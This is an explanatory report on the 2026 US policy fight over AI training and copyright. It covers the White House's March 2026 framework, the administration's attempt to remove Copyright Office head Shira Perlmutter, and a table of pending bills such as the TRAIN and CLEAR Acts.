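The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, did not ask for an exemption. It said the administration believes training "does not violate copyright laws", but acknowledged arguments to the contrary and supported letting the courts decide. It also asked Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision, which counts against a law requiring consent as much as against an exemption.

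The campaign may not be the reason officials left out the exemption. They do not mention the campaign, and their own view is enough to explain the omission: if training is already legal, companies don't need a new law to permit it. The Justice Department made the same argument in September in its court filing supporting OpenAI.

The officials suggested that Congress let rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to agree on prices. But they said the law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required". Illustrators could then negotiate as a group, but a developer confident of its fair use defence could decline to talk to them. The officials also recommended federal protection against unauthorised digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses.

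In a less noticed recommendation, the White House officials say states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. The governor signed that law in 2024, long before the campaign. A federal law that followed the White House's recommendation could override it, and artists could lose that disclosure.

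### The Copyright Office and its director

A year earlier, the administration had tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* dates the Office's report on AI training to 9 May 2025. The White House dismissed her the next day. Many of the artists' supporters concluded that the White House was punishing her for the report, which said that some commercial training goes beyond fair use.

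The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. Trump dismissed Perlmutter two days after removing her superior, the Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden, so her dismissal could have been part of a wider attempt to control the Library. Both motives could also have played a part.

Perlmutter sued, arguing that Todd Blanche, the Justice Department official Trump had chosen to replace Hayden, was not properly appointed and could not remove her (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). An appeals court let her stay in office during the case. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to overturn that order but said it was not ruling on the merits. In October the administration was again asking the appeals court to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

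Perlmutter has not pressed for the law the artists might want. According to Donaldson, she told senators in May 2026 that legislation on training may be premature while courts are still applying fair use and licensing markets are developing. She agrees with the White House on this, though it tried to dismiss her. Tillis worried that if Congress waits, courts could make rules narrower than Congress intended, as he thinks has happened in patent law.

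### The bills

| Bill | Main sponsors | Stage | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPIED Media Act | Maria Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 | Make companies liable for some unauthorised training |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 | Let copyright owners sue over training without their consent |
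| TRAIN Act | Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn; Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran | Introduced in the Senate, 2025, and the House, January 2026 | Let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer used their work |
| CLEAR Act | Adam Schiff and John Curtis | Introduced in the Senate, February 2026 | Make developers tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they used |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Marsha Blackburn | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Make companies liable for unauthorised training, among many other measures |

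The TRAIN Act would let a novelist who suspects that a developer copied her book obtain a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, for the relevant training records. At present she usually can't check without an expensive lawsuit. The CLEAR Act would instead make developers responsible for disclosure, which would help people who have no reason to suspect copying. C4IP's *Council for Innovation Promotion Applauds Introduction of the Copyright Labeling* (2026) welcomes the CLEAR Act as an important step towards transparency.

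Neither bill would require a developer to ask permission or pay. If the courts decide that training is fair use, the novelist would learn that a company had used her book but might have no claim against it. Disclosure would still help her if the records showed that the company had used a pirated copy.

The other three measures come closer to the signers' demand for consent, and they conflict directly with the White House's request that Congress stay out of the fair use dispute. This is true even of Blackburn's draft, which she named after the president and published two days before the White House framework. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the draft generally follows the administration's priorities but differs notably on copyright.

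Two coalition members, SAG-AFTRA and the Authors Guild, have endorsed the TRAIN Act, but Welch and his colleagues introduced the Senate version months before the campaign launched. Lawmakers introduced the House version and the CLEAR bill around the time of the launch or just after, but that timing alone doesn't show that the campaign influenced them.

In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*, written for the Copyright Alliance, Kim (2026) described "significant movements" on copyright-related legislation before the midterm elections. In mid-November, however, the Congressional Research Service still described all five measures in the table as proposals. Any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Copyright owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies, according to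 a survey the Service cites, so judges will probably decide more of these questions before Congress does.
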